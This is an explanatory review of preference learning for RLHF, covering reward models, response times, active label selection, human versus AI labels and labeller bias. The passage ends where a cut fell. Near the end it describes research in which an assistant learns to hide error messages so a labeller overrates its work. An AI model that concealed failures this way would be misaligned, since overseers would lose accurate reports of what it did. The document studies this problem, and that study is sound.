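Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise a more basic problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns goals into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. Any reward function could produce any behaviour with some planner, so behaviour alone can't rule out any goal.

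The Bradley–Terry formula provides a simple example of this. Utilities of 1 for A and 0 for B with β = 2 predict that the person picks A 88% of the time. Utilities of 0 for A and 1 for B with β = −2 predict the same, but in this case the person wants B and usually picks A by mistake. The comparisons can't rule out this second case, so developers exclude it by assuming that β is positive.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't identify a person's goals just by choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior. Flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner barely lengthens a description, so a person's goals and their exact opposites are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are probably simpler than the true one, such as that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habits, or wants only to do whatever they happen to do. A realistic account is longer because it has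 to specify each bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

They still hope that a few minimal assumptions about goals and errors, combined with enough data, will be sufficient to learn preferences. People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share some such assumptions. In their survey of RLHF, Kaufmann and colleagues add that a system that can ask questions is better placed than one that only watches, because it can choose questions that separate preferences from noise.

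This reply works well for random errors, since someone who slips 10% of the time will usually give the right answer if asked again. It works less well for consistent errors. Suppose a labeller always prefers the longer answer about wine stains. They may value thoroughness, or they may be impressed by length that doesn't help them. Either way, they will make the same choice if asked again. A developer could ask once more after the person has tried to wash the shirt, but would then have to assume that the later judgment is the better guide. Most people would accept that assumption, but the choices alone don't justify it. So for preference feedback, the theorem is more a reminder than a barrier. Every reward model relies on assumptions about human error, and the usual assumptions cover only random mistakes.

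### What response times add

One way to learn more from the same comparison is to record how long it took. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use widely, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold in favour of one. The evidence drifts toward the better option at a speed v, the difference in utility. The threshold b represents caution. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, note that the resulting choices follow the Bradley–Terry model:

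P(A over B) = σ(2 · b · v)

So 2b plays the role of β, and choices again reveal only the product of b and v. The average response time is (b/v) · tanh(b · v), which also depends on the ratio of b to v. (The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows from zero.) Of the two people who pick A 88% of the time, one has a utility gap of 1 and β = 2, so b = 1, and takes 0.76 time units on average. The other has a gap of 2 and β = 1, so b = 0.5, and takes 0.19, a quarter as long.

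Echenique and colleagues extend this to a crowd of anonymous labellers with different utilities, each of whom may answer only once. Their method estimates the threshold from the distribution of response times, then gives quick choices more weight because they tend to reflect stronger preferences. With enough data, it recovers the average utility difference, which can't be recovered from choices alone when people's utilities differ. The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold.

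They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They scored each estimate by how closely its direction matched the participants' average preferences, with 1 as a perfect match. With 5,000 choices, the method scored about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The gain agrees with the theory but is small. Comparing two payments is also very different from reading two long chatbot answers.

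The evidence on text is less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of each labeller's response times, training the reward model to give larger reward gaps to faster comparisons. With simulated response times, it needed only 61–83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. On MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, real response times didn't help. One possible reason is that the workers also had to rate and explain their choices, which could have obscured how long they took to decide.

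Labellers' own reports of whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score on a separate test of reward models by only 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair worked best on real text, raising the score by 3 points. But agreement measures how widely people share a preference. It reveals little about how strongly any one of them holds it, because all four may only slightly prefer the same answer.

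### Testing learned utilities on new choices

A more direct test is to learn someone's utilities and then predict choices they haven't yet made. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 26 people. Each compared the overall results of two possible systems for allocating donor hearts, described by six measures such as years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. They could also answer "too close to call".

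The researchers assumed that utility is a weighted sum of the six measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, with weights that add up to 1. This assumption takes the place of the gambles described above. If someone is indifferent between a gain of 0.1 on one measure and a gain of 0.3 on another, the first measure must have three times the weight of the second. Each answer rules out the weights that conflict with it, and after about 40 questions on average, only a narrow range of weights remained. Years of life gained received an average weight of 0.37, waiting-list survival 0.28 and the distance a heart has to travel 0.04.

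Each person then answered ten new questions. The learned utilities predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding the 12 "too close to call" answers. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when the researchers allowed errors of up to 0.1 in utility, so most misses involved options that the model scored as nearly equal. Among the 13 people who had explained their choices in writing, the weighted sum predicted 82.3% of answers. Language models, which are more flexible, predicted at most 79.2% when given the same answers and explanations.

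These results show that a few dozen comparisons can capture much of how a person makes trade-offs, at least when six numbers describe the options. The value of a chatbot's answer doesn't reduce to six known measures. The sample was also small and came from academic communities, and the study excluded people who quit early. Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy on the average weights. In simulations with 2019 data, it achieved 95% of the utility that perfect foresight would allow, compared with 66% for current US policy. But this score is calculated from the learned utilities, so it can't show whether they are right.

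### Are preferences the right thing to measure?

Some critics doubt that people have a stable utility to find. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences leave out much of the content of people's values, that some values can't be placed on a common scale, and that a rational person need not maximise expected utility.

Someone may be unable to choose between a transplant system that saves more years of life and one that is fairer to poor patients. If the two had equal utility, a slight improvement to either should make the person prefer it, but many people would still be unable to choose. Their preferences are then incomplete, which violates the first of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so they can't be represented by assigning a single number to each option. The Bradley–Terry model would assign the two systems equal utility and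 wrongly predict that a small improvement to one would lead the person to prefer it.

People may also construct preferences when asked for them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which question order changed how people assessed their own values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that people change their answers when they believe a system will learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. They suggest treating preference feedback as survey measurements, which depend on wording and setting, instead of as observations of something fixed.

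The heart-transplant study partly answers this objection. If people had invented each preference from nothing, their earlier answers couldn't have predicted about three quarters of the later ones. But the later questions came right after the earlier ones and used the same format, so the result shows consistency within one sitting, not over months or across different ways of asking. The objection is also weaker for everyday requests. A person who needs a clean shirt tonight chooses the short answer for a clear reason.

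Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected agree on these standards. Labellers could still compare answers, but they would judge them against the standards instead of reporting which they like. Developers already do some of this. OpenAI, for example, told InstructGPT's labellers to reward humility. Choices made under such instructions may be a better guide to how an assistant should behave, but they are weaker evidence of the labeller's own utility.

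## How many judgments does it take, and can AI labels replace human ones?

In 2026 a human comparison costs about $1 or more, and sometimes over $10, according to Lambert. A comparison from an AI model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. At these prices, the nearly 65,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected for summarisation would cost about $65,000 or more from people and less than $650 from a model. Lambert adds that the price of human labour stays roughly the same, while models get better at the task and cheaper to run.

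Developers can save money by choosing more carefully which questions to ask people, or by having a model judge instead. Both can work, but the savings depend on what the labels are for.

### Why reward models have to generalise

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of people prefer the short answer about wine stains to the long one. To estimate that share to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the number of people to ask is

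n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / 0.05²

where p is the true share. The number is largest when people are evenly split, at about 384. That is at least $384 for a single pair of answers, and halving the margin of error would take four times as many people.

Measuring every pair this precisely would be impractical for training a reward model. InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts with at least six pairs each, which would have required about 76 million judgments. Developers instead ask about most pairs once and rely on the reward model to generalise. If labellers choose the shorter answers to questions about wine stains, resetting a router and boiling eggs, the reward model can learn that labellers value brevity in answers to practical requests.

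The number of judgments needed, known as the sample complexity, therefore depends less on how many pairs exist than on how much the reward model has to learn. Theorists usually study a simple case in which d numerical features describe each answer and the reward is a weighted sum of them, so that there are d weights to learn. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, report that earlier guarantees for this case typically take the form

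error ≤ C · d / √n

Here n is the number of comparisons, C stands for constants and slowly growing terms, and the error is how much worse the answer with the highest learned reward can be than the truly best one. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and so does doubling the number of features. These are worst-case guarantees, so they don't show how many labels an easier problem would need.

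### How much one answer reveals

Some comparisons are much more useful for training a reward model than others. If one answer about wine stains is helpful and the other is gibberish, nearly everyone will choose the first, so the developer pays a dollar for a judgment that was easy to predict.

The Bradley–Terry model makes this precise. Let g be the reward gap between two answers and p = σ(g) the chance that a labeller picks the better one. When the labeller does so, the slope of the log-probability with respect to g is 1 − p. When the labeller picks the other answer, the slope is −p. The average squared slope is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity:

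information = p · (1 − p)² + (1 − p) · p² = p(1 − p)

The information from a comparison is largest, at 0.25, when the two options are evenly matched. When their utilities differ by 4, p is 98.2% and the information is 0.0177, about one fourteenth as much.

| Reward gap | Chance of picking the better answer | Answers as informative as 100 on an even pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 127 |
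| 2 | 88% | 238 |
| 4 | 98% | 1,415 |

The table is about measuring the size of the gap. Finding out which answer is better is a different task, and large gaps make it easier. The number of answers that takes is roughly proportional to

1 / [p(1 − p) · g²]

By this formula, a pair with a gap of 0.1 needs about 79 times as many answers as a pair with a gap of 1, while a gap of 4 needs slightly fewer than a gap of 1. Close pairs are informative but take many answers to settle, so a developer has to decide whether settling them is worth it.

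### Choosing which pairs to ask about

In active selection, a program uses the answers collected so far to choose the next questions. Zhao and Jun propose a simple version. It starts with a pool of unlabelled pairs and fits a reward model to whatever labels exist. For each pair, it then computes an estimated gap and a margin of error, and it selects the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated gap|

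A labeller compares the two answers, the program refits the reward model, and the cycle repeats.

For example, suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3 with a margin of 2, and another has an estimated gap of 0.2 with a margin of 0.8. The first gap lies between 1 and 5, so it is already clear which answer is better. The second lies between −0.6 and 1, so either answer could be better. The rule therefore picks the second pair, while a method based only on uncertainty would pick the first.

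The savings can be large in theory. Zhao and Jun consider a case with d separate features, each tested by its own pair, where every gap is 1 except one, which has a small value ε. A method that only reduces uncertainty needs on the order of d/ε² labels because it keeps requesting labels for pairs whose preferred option is already clear. Their rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and a small gap of 0.1, that is about 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

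They also prove a guarantee for a more elaborate method, one that classifies every pair in the pool correctly with probability at least 1 − δ. The leading term in the number of labels is ρ\*, multiplied by logarithmic factors, where

ρ\* = min over w of max over z of [zᵀ H(w)⁻¹ z / g(z)²]

In this formula, z is the difference between the features of the two answers in a pair, g(z) is the pair's reward gap, and w is the share of questions spent on each pair. H(w) is the average information per question, which is the sum of p(1 − p) · zzᵀ over the pairs, weighted by w. The fraction is large when a pair's gap is small or hard to estimate, so the formula uses the w that makes the hardest pair as easy as possible. Zhao and Jun show that no method can improve much on this leading term. If the largest gap is 4, a method could improve on it by at most a factor of about 7, ignoring logarithms.

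This result describes how the difficulty of a problem scales, and it isn't a practical estimate of how many labels are needed. The method starts with a warm-up phase whose length grows with the square of the number of features. With 1,000 features, the stated formula gives more than a billion labels before active selection starts. At the end, the method must also collect fresh labels for every pair it selected, because the proof holds only if the choice of questions doesn't depend on earlier answers.

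Zhao and Jun therefore used the simple rule on real data. They took human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, hid the labels, and revealed them 50 at a time for the comparisons each method chose. Over 50 runs, their rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection. They also used each method's reward model to pick the best of eight chatbot answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Two other reward models, acting as judges, favoured the rule's picks over those of every alternative on average, although some of the differences could be chance. The language model that supplied the features stayed fixed, so these results apply to a much simpler reward model than developers usually train.

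### When clear pairs teach more than close ones

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which pairs to label. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models wrote an answer. A group of small reward models predicted each answer's reward, and the researchers used the spread of these predictions to measure uncertainty. A selection rule then chose two answers, and a large language model judged which was better, rating each from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The researchers retrained the reward models before moving to the next batch of prompts.

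The researchers used the labelled pairs to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO, which they tested on four benchmarks, and to train a separate reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
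| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Small model against large model, no labels (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For fine-tuning, choosing pairs with large gaps worked much better than choosing at random, while choosing the most uncertain pairs worked worse. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large gaps outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed more data, about 40,000 pairs, to match the results of training on a full dataset without active selection.

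This is consistent with the p(1 − p) formula, which concerns how precisely a judgment measures the gap between two answers. DPO instead uses a comparison to make one answer more likely and the other less likely, so it benefits from a clear contrast. Melikidze and colleagues also point out that labels are noisier when both answers are similarly strong. An AI judge may add to this problem, because a small bias toward length or style is more likely to decide the result when the answers are close.

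More surprisingly, DeltaQwen, in the last row of the table, gave the best fine-tuning result without any judgments. It pairs an answer from a model with 0.6 billion parameters with one from a model with 32 billion, and assumes the larger model's answer is better. But a reward model trained on these pairs did much worse than one trained on random pairs, and the advantage disappeared with two other fine-tuning algorithms, IPO and SimPO. The researchers blame a lack of variety, since every comparison involves the same two models.

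These savings matter most when humans provide the labels, which the experiment didn't test. Generating 30 answers per prompt takes a lot of computing. That makes sense if it avoids 50,000 human labels at $1 or more each, but much less so if each label costs under a cent, as the judge's labels did here.

### A test with human labels

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tried active selection with people's labels, but on simulated robots instead of chatbots. They compared five ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty, using only 60 questions after a small starting set. In most experiments, however, a program generated the labels from the true reward, with some errors added deliberately.

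Their selection rule is meant to separate two reasons why a prediction might be close to 50%. People may be torn between the options, or the reward model may not have learned what they prefer. Suppose two candidate reward models fit the data equally well. If both predict a 50% chance that a labeller will prefer clip A, the labeller's answer can't help the developer decide between them. If one predicts 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but the answer gives about 0.71 bits of information, out of a possible 1, about which model is right. The rule selects the pair of clips with the highest expected information.

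With simulated labels, active selection clearly helped three of the five methods, including a group of five separately trained reward models, but didn't help a fourth. The fifth, the study's own method, was the best or close to the best overall. For that method, active selection was only slightly better than random selection, and the difference could be chance (p = 0.077). Active selection may help less when a method learns better from each answer.

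With real crowdsourced labels, active selection didn't beat random selection for any of the five methods. This is weaker evidence against active selection than it seems, because none of the reward models fitted those labels well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the labels mixed several people's preferences, while their method assumes a single labeller. If so, active selection could even do worse than random selection by using up labels on pairs that look uncertain because people disagree about them, which more labels wouldn't change.

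In Zhou and Biyik's simulated tests, the methods differed clearly in how well their reward models predicted preferences, but the robot policies trained on these rewards all performed about equally well. Reaching the same predictive accuracy with fewer labels still saves labelling effort, but better accuracy may not lead to better behaviour.

### Signals that cost less than a comparison

Developers can also use signals that people give without being paid. A chatbot user who is unhappy with an answer may complain, rephrase the question or give up. These signals are nearly free and come from people with real needs, but they are much harder to interpret than a comparison.

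Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are bad, and users complain about 10% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. A complaint is strong evidence, since 83% of complaints follow a bad answer. But 94% of answers draw no complaint, and silence only lowers the probability that an answer was bad from 50% to 48%. A complaint concerns a single answer, so it doesn't show which alternative the user would have preferred. And users who complain may want different things from those who leave without complaining. Melikidze and colleagues add that developers who rely on indirect signals have little control over their quality or the topics they cover.

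Another option is to make more training data from the labels that people have already given. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) started with 1,000 human comparisons and converted each answer into the list of numbers that a language model uses to represent it. A small network compressed these lists, added random noise and expanded them again, producing slightly different versions of the preferred and rejected answers. They then paired these versions to create new comparisons without writing any text. They report that this worked better than having language models write and label new answers, and was 18 times faster.

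They also prove that a synthetic pair keeps nearly the same reward gap as the original if the noise is small and the network reconstructs the numbers accurately. This is reassuring about quality, but the synthetic pairs are still variations on 1,000 existing judgments. If none of those judgments concerned medical advice, the new pairs won't help us learn what people want from it.

### Spending one budget on several kinds of label

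Comparisons are not always the best thing to buy. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, consider a researcher who has free predictions from two AI models and can pay for two kinds of human judgment. A full judgment gives the correct value, such as a score for how polite a message is. A preference only reveals which model's prediction is closer to it. If a preference costs 1 and a full judgment costs c, the budget is

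c · (full judgments) + (preferences) ≤ budget

Their method uses a small set of fully judged items to estimate how much each kind of label would reduce the uncertainty in the final result, then divides the budget accordingly. In the simplest version, preferences are worth including if

c > (information gained from a full judgment) / (information gained from a preference)

If a full judgment costs ten times as much as a preference but is only six times as informative, the researcher should buy at least some preferences. But when full judgments contain information that the other data lacks, preferences can't replace them entirely, because the uncertainty grows without limit as the share of full judgments falls to zero.

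Dong and colleagues tested this by estimating how politeness relates to hedging phrases such as "I think" in 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. A mixed budget gave clearly narrower confidence intervals than spending everything on full judgments, and the intervals still contained the right value about 90% of the time, as intended. But they derived the preferences from the human scores instead of asking people to compare predictions, so the test leaves out the mistakes people would make. It also estimates a single statistic, and nobody has shown that the same rule works for training a reward model.

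### From labels to principles

AI feedback replaces human labellers with a language model. Anthropic introduced it in 2022 as part of constitutional AI, which Lambert describes as the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. People write a list of principles, called a constitution, and the model applies them.

In the first part of the method, a model answers a question, checks its answer against a principle such as "Is the answer encouraging violence?", and revises it. The model repeats this several times with different principles, and developers then fine-tune it on the final answers. In the second part, a model receives a question, two answers, and one or more principles, and picks the answer that is better and fits the principles more closely. Developers then train on these preference labels as they would on human ones.

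Suppose someone asks how many painkillers they can take at once. Answer A gives the recommended limit and describes the signs of an overdose, and answer B gives only a number. A model applying a principle about avoiding harm labels A as the better answer. Early systems compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A and B as its next word. Today's systems more often have the model write out its reasoning before it chooses.

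People still make judgments in this process, but about general rules instead of individual answers, which makes those judgments much easier to revise. If Anthropic changes a principle, a model can relabel 65,000 pairs for less than $650, while human labellers would have to start again. But a principle doesn't settle every case. In constitutional AI, the labelling model still has to judge whether a detailed answer about painkillers is helpful or dangerous.

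How well AI labels can replace human ones depends partly on the task. According to Lambert, early studies found that AI feedback could replace human feedback completely, especially when the tests covered only chat. Later studies with broader tests, including some reasoning tasks, got the best results by sending difficult cases to people and the rest to a model. Lambert recommends that newcomers start with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human labels eventually. Companies often regard their human data as a major competitive advantage, which suggests that they still find it worth the price. Outsiders can't check this because companies publish little about how they use the data.

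### Combining people and models: Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public evidence on combining human and AI labels. They collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from more than 40 public sources, and tried to find out which labels they could trust.

The first stage covered about 1 million pairs in eight rounds. Human annotators checked one set of pairs, and language models labelled another. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones to find its mistakes. For every mistake, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked data. They retrieved fewer when the reward model was right but unsure, for example four if it had given the correct answer a probability of 55% and one if it had given 90%. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with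 similar human-labelled examples in their instructions, and the researchers combined their votes.

The second stage involved no new human labels. The researchers kept a pair if the first-stage reward model agreed with its existing label, and otherwise used language models to decide. They also trained a separate reward model only on the pairs that people had checked, and used it to filter out labels that conflicted with human judgment. About 26 million pairs remained.

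Liu and colleagues trained eight reward models on this data, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The best model trained only on the 26 million pairs had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model they tested had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. Even their 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2. They then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in pairs they had discarded and added those pairs to the training data. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average to 88.6, apparently because many of the discarded labels were consistently wrong.

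In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on the researchers' starting model. But training on about 290,000 checked pairs, or 1.8% of that version, was enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

To see where the gains came from, Liu and colleagues repeated the first round with different kinds of checking. The average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points, which could be chance, when language models checked the pairs on their own, and by 2.3 points when people checked them. Adding similar human-labelled examples to the language models' instructions improved their labels by a further 0.9 points. These results favour human labels, though a second experiment complicates the comparison.

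In that experiment, the same annotators worked under three conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. When they also saw AI-written notes on what a good answer to that question needed, the gain was 1.1 points. When they followed the full procedure, with search engines for checking facts and language models for running code, the gain was 3.2 points. The three sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before any checking, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided human judgment may not be real.

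Most of the benefit therefore came from people who had time, guidance and tools, including AI tools. An annotator who spends a few seconds on each pair may add little more than a language model does. The experiment covers only the first round, and Liu and colleagues suggest that their AI labellers may have been too weak. Better models could have narrowed the difference since then.

### Are human labels noisy and AI labels biased?

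Lambert offers a rule of thumb: human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. As with the random and consistent errors discussed earlier, more labels reduce only the noise. If a developer estimates the share of people who prefer answer A, the average squared error is

error² = bias² + p(1 − p) / n

Suppose people are evenly split, but a language model's labels imply a share of 60%, a bias of 10 percentage points. The typical error with 25 unbiased human answers is also 10 points, so 26 human answers, at about $1 each, would be more accurate than any number of these AI labels. If the model's bias is only 2 points, matching it takes 625 human answers. AI labels are then a much better buy, because few developers could spend $625 or more on every pair.

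There is good evidence for half of the rule, that AI labels are biased. Lambert cites several studies in which language models preferred their own answers to those of other models, and others in which they judged inconsistently, so AI labels have some noise too. Developers can reduce the noise by asking a model the same question several times. They can reduce the bias by combining different models, as Liu and colleagues did, but only where the models' biases differ.

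This kind of bias can also affect the test. In the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, an AI judge supplied all the labels, and the largest gains came on AlpacaEval 2, where another AI judge scores the answers. The largest-gap rule raised the score there by 0.281, compared with 0.040 on mathematics problems that have a correct answer. The trained model may have become a much better assistant, but it may also have learned to write answers that AI judges score highly, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two.

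The claim that human labels have low bias is less certain. The labellers who compared summaries for Stiennon and colleagues tended to favour longer ones, which may also be a bias. The Skywork-Reward-V2 results could also mean that people and models both make many mistakes without tools, and that tools correct some of them. To separate noise from bias, researchers would have to ask people and models about the same pairs many times and compare their answers with a trusted one. For a question of taste, the only trusted answer is what the person wants, so what counts as bias depends on whose preferences the labels are meant to capture.

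### People the model doesn't represent

When someone chooses the short answer about wine stains, the choice reflects that person's utility, even if imperfectly. A language model's choice is instead a prediction of what people prefer, based on the text and feedback the model learned from. The prediction may be very good for people whose preferences appear often in that data. For other people, the model will still produce a label, but it has little data to base it on.

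Suppose a health service is building a chatbot for elderly patients, 70% of whom prefer short answers, but an AI judge picks the short answer only 20% of the time. Labelling 100,000 pairs with this judge would cost less than $1,000 and give a very precise estimate of the judge's 20% rate instead of the patients' 70%. The labels alone wouldn't reveal the error, because the judge would be consistent throughout.

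A modest number of human answers would reveal it, and the AI labels could still be useful. Dong and colleagues build on a technique called prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human sample to correct a large set of predictions:

estimate = AI average on all pairs + average of (human − AI) on the sample

Suppose the service asks patients about 400 of the pairs, and they choose the short answer 68% of the time. The AI judge chooses it 18% of the time on the same 400 pairs and 20% of the time on the full set. The correction is the 50-point gap between the patients and the judge, so the estimate is 20% + 50%, or 70%. This estimate is more precise than the human sample alone if the judge is more likely to choose the short answer on pairs where patients choose it. Otherwise, the AI labels only add noise, and the service would do better to use the 400 human answers alone.

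The correction applies only to the people in the sample. If the 400 answers came from young contractors instead of elderly patients, the formula would give an equally precise estimate of what young contractors prefer. AI labels can make an estimate from a small number of human answers more precise, but those answers still have to come from the people the system is for.

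## How reliable are the judgments people give?

Even a system's intended users can misjudge its answers. Someone comparing two answers about wine stains might misread one, or trust the more confident one even though its advice would make the stain permanent. Collecting more labels averages out random errors, such as misreadings, but not systematic ones, such as a shared tendency to trust a confident tone.

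If each labeller independently has a 75% chance of picking the better answer, the majority of three labellers is right with probability

0.75³ + 3 · 0.75² · 0.25 = 0.84

With five labellers, the majority's accuracy rises to 90%. But if a shared bias lowers each labeller's chance of being right about some pair to 40%, the majority of three labellers is right only 35% of the time, and the majority of 101 only about 2% of the time.

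Real labels contain both independent errors, which a majority vote reduces, and errors that many people share. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labels, agreement with the researchers' own choices rose from 72% to 77%. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by the company's Gemini models. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of five or six people. If errors were independent and every sentence equally hard, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so many people must have misjudged the same sentences.

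### What agreement rates imply

The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A separate group, hired to test the model, agreed 77.3% of the time. Newer figures are similar. Experts comparing research reports agreed 71.4% of the time in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), with more agreement on law and science than on the arts and daily life. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on a sample of 300 prompts. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers sided with the majority of their colleagues 66.2% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the documents.

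These rates limit how well a reward model can predict individual choices. If each labeller picks the more popular answer with probability p, two labellers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. This could happen if each labeller had an 84% chance of choosing the more popular answer on every pair, and a reward model that always predicted that answer would then match 84% of labels. It could also happen if labellers were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and then no model could match more than 72.6%. The highest accuracy a reward model could reach is therefore between 73% and 84%. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers whose data they had learned from and 69.6% of choices by other labellers, which is nearly as accurate as using one labeller's choices to predict another's.

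The study of research reports treats its 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound for any model. That bound is too low if labellers lean consistently one way on most pairs, because a model can learn the majority's choice even though individuals sometimes disagree with it. *TASTE* (2026) calculates two upper bounds for a panel of five graphic designers. The first is 74.1%, which is how often the average designer sided with the panel's majority. The second is 76.7%, which is what a model would score if it was right on every clear case and guessed on the split ones.

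Ceilings on accuracy also differ by subject. *DualEval* (2026) reports that, excluding ties, a proprietary reward model predicted the human choice 87.5% of the time in mathematics but 74% in coding and on general prompts.

These figures measure how well a model predicts labels, not how well it tracks utility. If labellers agree because they all favour longer answers, a reward model can score highly by learning the same bias. Disagreement isn't always error, since people may want different things and a person's own answer can change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants preferred the same response three days later in only 68% of comparisons.

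### Length, confidence and facts

Researchers have to separate length from quality to measure how much length sways people. Yang and colleagues had lawyers compare an AI model's answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three levels of quality. The lawyers preferred the better answer in 66.9% of comparisons, but it was also the longer one in 99.3% of them. The researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the better ones, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The lawyers now preferred the better answer in 43.7% of these pairs, down from 70.3%.

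Suppose length helps the better answer by L when it is longer and hurts it by the same amount when it is shorter, while other differences contribute Q in both cases:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L and 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Then L is 13.3 percentage points and Q is 7.0, so length accounts for about two thirds of the original advantage. The estimate is imprecise, and some of L may not be bias, because a longer legal answer may cover more of the issues and rewriting may have changed the answer's quality. However, lawyers in the original comparisons weren't more likely to choose the longer answer when the difference in length was bigger, which suggests that they were reacting to which answer was longer rather than to how much more it covered.

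Preferring longer answers can reduce accuracy. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that models make more factual errors in longer answers because they run out of reliable facts and add speculative details. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

Confidence has a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the outputs and another marked their errors. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive text. They also thought cautious answers contained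 more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found that they contained fewer. The researchers' labels aren't neutral, because they knew what they were testing, but the labels are probably more careful than the crowdworkers'.

A separate experiment by Hosking and colleagues measured how much each type of error lowered an output's overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors much less. This may be partly because checking a fact takes more effort than spotting a refusal. First impressions also affected the error labels. When the researchers showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question, the crowdworkers marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, though its facts were no worse. Asking labellers to rate accuracy separately therefore doesn't fully solve the problem.

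### Judging what one can't see

Labellers may also lack the information to judge well. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study an assistant that installs software while the labeller sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log shows nothing, the labeller has to guess whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried it.

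Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. The installation works half the time. Installing openly is worth 0.5 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0. But suppose the labeller thinks an empty log means a hidden failure only 10% of the time and otherwise means no attempt. An empty log then looks worth −0.6, so hiding errors appears to be worth

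0.5 · 6 + 0.5 · (−0.6) = 2.7

Training on this labeller's choices teaches the assistant to hide errors, and would do so unless the labeller thought that at least 83% of empty logs concealed a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better than the truly best one partly because the labeller overestimates it more. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real utility to avoid being underestimated. For example, suppose an installer normally prints nothing when it succeeds. If the labeller assumes that an empty log means nothing was attempted, the assistant learns to produce a long report that the labeller would rather not read.

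They prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever the policies that look best differ from those that are best. The main step follows from an identity:

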